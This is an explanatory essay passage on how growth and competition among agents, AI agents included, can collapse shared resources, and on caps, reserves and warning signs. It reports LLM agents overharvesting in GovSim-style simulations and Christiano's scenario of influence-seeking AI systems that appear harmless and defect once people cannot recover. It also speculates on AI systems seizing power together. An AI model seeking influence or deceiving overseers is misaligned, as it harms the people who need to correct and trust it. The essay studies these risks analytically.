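In a separate 2018 paper, *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions*, *Pseudomonas veronii* made its surroundings so alkaline that it died out, and adding buffer saved it. The experiments compared phosphate buffer at 10 and 100 millimolar, and the higher concentration often changed the final pH only slightly and saved populations by delaying the shift. But the extra buffer harmed *Corynebacterium ammoniagenes*, which has to make its surroundings more alkaline to thrive, by raising the number of starting cells needed for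 any to survive.

These experiments are good evidence that growth can destroy the conditions it depends on. They are weaker evidence about competition, because a population of identical cells can poison itself without any variant outcompeting another. Companies can also monitor a shared resource and change course, which bacteria cannot.

### A threshold that no agent can see

Collapse doesn't require greed either. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, describes a failure among AI systems that all want the same thing. Each agent $i$ controls one quantity $x_i$ and tries to raise it. What they all want is

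$$G = \begin{cases} a + \sum x_i & \text{if } \sum x_i \le T \\ a - \sum x_i & \text{if } \sum x_i > T \end{cases}$$

Suppose there are ten agents, with $a = 100$ and a threshold of $T = 25$. If each agent's number is 2.4, the total is 24 and the result is 124. If each agent improves its own number to 2.6, the total rises to 26 and the result falls to 74. No agent can see the others' numbers, so none can tell that the total has passed the threshold.

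Manheim compares this to overfishing in several regions, where each group sees only its local fish and the whole population collapses. However, his formula depends only on current values, so agents that went back to 2.4 would immediately get 124 again, whereas a collapsed fishery recovers very slowly. The model therefore shows how agents can cross a threshold by accident, but not why they might be unable to return, which the fishery example explains.

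Manheim also cited two pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other and raised the price of a biology book to tens of millions of dollars. Nothing collapsed, and he described the failures of this kind up to 2018 as minimally disruptive. He expected more capable agents to cause worse ones, partly because people often discover such limits only by exceeding them.

### Language models that share a resource

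Researchers have tested language models on problems like the shared fishery. The best-known test is GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. Five agents share a lake of fish, a pasture or a river that factories pollute. Each month they harvest and then discuss what to do next.

In the version described in *Theory of Scene* (2026), the pool holds at most 100 units. After each harvest, whatever remains doubles, up to that limit, and the pool collapses if it falls below 5. Five agents can therefore take 10 each forever. If one agent takes 11 every round and the others keep taking 10, the pool starts successive rounds at 100, 98, 94, 86, 70 and 38, and the sixth harvest empties it. If all five take 11, the pool is empty after four rounds, and the group has harvested 195 units instead of the 600 it could have taken over twelve rounds.

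Most of the groups in the original GovSim study failed to preserve the resource, according to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026). *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of those failures to the models' inability to reason about the long-term effects of their harvests. Those models date from 2024, but *Draining the Energy Commons* cites experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation. In other work from 2025, agents that explicitly considered future consequences conserved more than shortsighted ones.

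Later versions of the simulation more closely resemble a market of rivals. *Theory of Scene* removes the discussion between rounds and a hint about what would happen if every agent acted the same way. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* gives one agent the right to take everything left in the pool, somewhat as a cloud provider could cut off its customers.

Agents can also change the rules in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026). After each harvest, five agents discuss possible laws, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. The laws can fine agents, move resources between them or remove an agent from the group. In the hardest setting, harvesting the fishery isn't enough to keep all five alive. The agents readily drafted laws that would have removed members and saved the rest, but almost never passed them. The researchers could make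 the agents more or less willing to sacrifice themselves or others.

The agents could already write a solution, so the difficulty was in adopting one. Voting against removing a member may be a decent instinct in a simulated village, but it would be a poor way to decide which trading agents to shut down during a crash. An operator should keep that decision outside the group.

All of this evidence comes from simulations. In GovSim, all five agents use the same model (*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, 2025), so a group's failure may be one model's mistake repeated five times. The agents in the law-making version save a memory of each round, but none of these agents faces a rival company that rewrites its tools or weights.

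### When the means of recovery fail too

A collapse does less damage if people can rebuild. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano describes how they could lose that ability. He expects training to produce some systems that seek influence, because systems can gain it by being useful and looking harmless. Now and then a system fails, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. People fix these small failures so well that they may never get a medium-sized failure as a warning.

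Meanwhile, people hand over so much work that they could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure and expects it to begin with a shock such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems meet conditions unlike their training and fail. Their failures worsen the disruption and push other systems further outside their training conditions, while frightened people make mistakes of their own. Once recovery is impossible, the influence-seeking systems also have less incentive to behave well, because their future influence now depends more on their position after the disaster.

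A system can lose its capacity to recover even if no agent seeks influence. Suppose a fault stops 300 delivery agents in a city whose pharmacies have enough medicine for 60 days. Engineers with working AI tools can repair ten agents a day and finish in 30 days. If the fault also stops their tools and they can repair only one agent a day, they need 300 days. The same number of delivery agents have stopped, but the pharmacies now run out of medicine before most deliveries resume.

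Woods (2025) lists findings about automated aircraft systems that hid each other's faults. When one system compensated for another's fault, it could put the aircraft into an unusual state that was even harder for the crew to recover from. Automatic repair among AI agents could similarly make a network look healthy until the remaining people had no chance of fixing it.

Shared weaknesses also undermine recovery plans, since a backup that relies on the failed model adds almost no protection. Dung and Mai (2025) similarly argue that the success of layered AI safety techniques depends on how correlated their failures are.

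In the discussion under *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman objected that the intermediate stages of such a story are unstable. If AI systems are fairly well aligned with human aims, people will quickly use them to build better-aligned ones and undo much of the damage. If people have already lost the power to do that, they will go on to lose nearly all control. This is a good reason to doubt that a long decline would stop partway. It gives less reassurance that people would repair ordinary erosion, because they have to notice a problem before they can use AI to fix it, and a company that spends nothing on repairs may first take customers from those that do.

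Wei Dai warned that AI could cause disaster in many ways, and that a vivid story about one might make readers forget the others. Christiano replied that some of Dai's alternatives would make his own scenario worse, while others were separate problems. He also said his median expectation was that people would solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

Influential AI systems might also police one another, because they would have the most to lose in a general collapse. Every government depends on generals who could in theory all seize power at once but rarely do. It can happen without close coordination, though, as when many Chinese commanders became warlords around the same time in the early twentieth century. Whether AI systems would restrain one another depends on what they wanted and what they expected to keep after a collapse, and neither is known.

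### Caps and protected reserves

A cap works best if it limits total use. If each of the ten fishers may take 2.4, the stock holds at 60, but when an eleventh arrives with the same allowance, the total catch rises to 26.4 and the stock collapses. Manheim likewise doubts that making each agent settle for "good enough" would prevent failures caused by interactions between agents.

Lowering the cap on the total catch by a sixth, from 24 to 20, raises the largest sudden loss the stock can survive from 20 to about 45. Whether this is worth the smaller catch depends on how likely large shocks are, which no company can estimate well from a few quiet years.

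The type of cap may matter more than its size. Suppose each user may take 4% of the current stock per unit of time instead of a fixed amount. The stock still settles at 60 and the users still get 24 in total, but the threshold disappears. If a shock reduces the stock to 30, the total take falls to 12 while growth is 21, so the stock recovers. A software company could apply this to review by admitting updates in proportion to the number of reviewers free that week. The method depends on up-to-date measurements, because if the users still believe the stock is 60, they will keep taking 24 and the old threshold will return.

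With a protected reserve, use stops before the stock reaches the danger zone. Suppose each user wants 2.6, but fishing stops whenever the stock is below 50. The stock then hovers around 50, and the users get an average of 25 in total instead of the 26 they wanted. They lose 4% but avoid the collapse. For AI agents, the reserve might be a team that can run deliveries by hand and practises every month, or computers that agents cannot use for ordinary work.

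Competition will also put pressure on the reserve, because its owner can always save money by using it just once, and most of the time nothing will go wrong. A reserve is therefore safer if the people who control it do not answer to those who would profit from using it. It also has to suit the system, since the buffer that saved one bacterium hindered another.

### Early-warning signs

The last column of the fish table suggests a warning sign. As the total take $H$ approaches 25, the stock recovers more slowly from small shocks. The rate at which it returns to its stable level is

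$$0.2\sqrt{25 - H}$$

so recovery slows sharply just before the threshold, even while the catch is rising. An operator could test a review team by adding a small, planned batch of updates and timing how long the backlog takes to clear. If the same batch takes three times as long as it did last year, the team has less to spare.

Slower recovery can also be a false alarm. If the fish grew half as fast and the users took half as much, the stable stock would still be 60 and the tipping point 40. The stock would recover half as fast, but it could survive the same sudden loss as before.

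Missed warnings are more worrying with self-modifying agents. The warning sign appears only if the system approaches its limit slowly enough for someone to measure it. If all ten users go from taking 2.1 each to 2.6 in one overnight update, the stock goes from a safe state to having no stable state, and the last test before the update will have shown a healthy recovery. A large shock can also destroy a stock that recovers quickly from small ones. Measuring recovery also takes longer near the limit. At 2.49 each, a disturbance takes 11 time units to halve, about half the time the stock would take to fall from 60 to zero at 2.6.

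Other signs can sometimes help. Parvinen and Dieckmann note that the population declines smoothly before one kind of collapse, which managers would probably notice. Before the other kind, they expect larger or differently timed swings, and they caution against relying on a gradual decline as a warning.

Even a good test is hard to act on when the danger it detects is rare. Suppose a system is close to collapse in 2% of weeks, and a test detects 80% of those weeks but also gives a false alarm in 10% of the safe ones. Only about one alarm in seven will be real. A company that stopped all its agents at every alarm would usually be stopping them unnecessarily while its rivals kept working. It could respond more often if it only slowed the release of updates after one alarm, and stopped all its agents only when a second, different sign also indicated danger.
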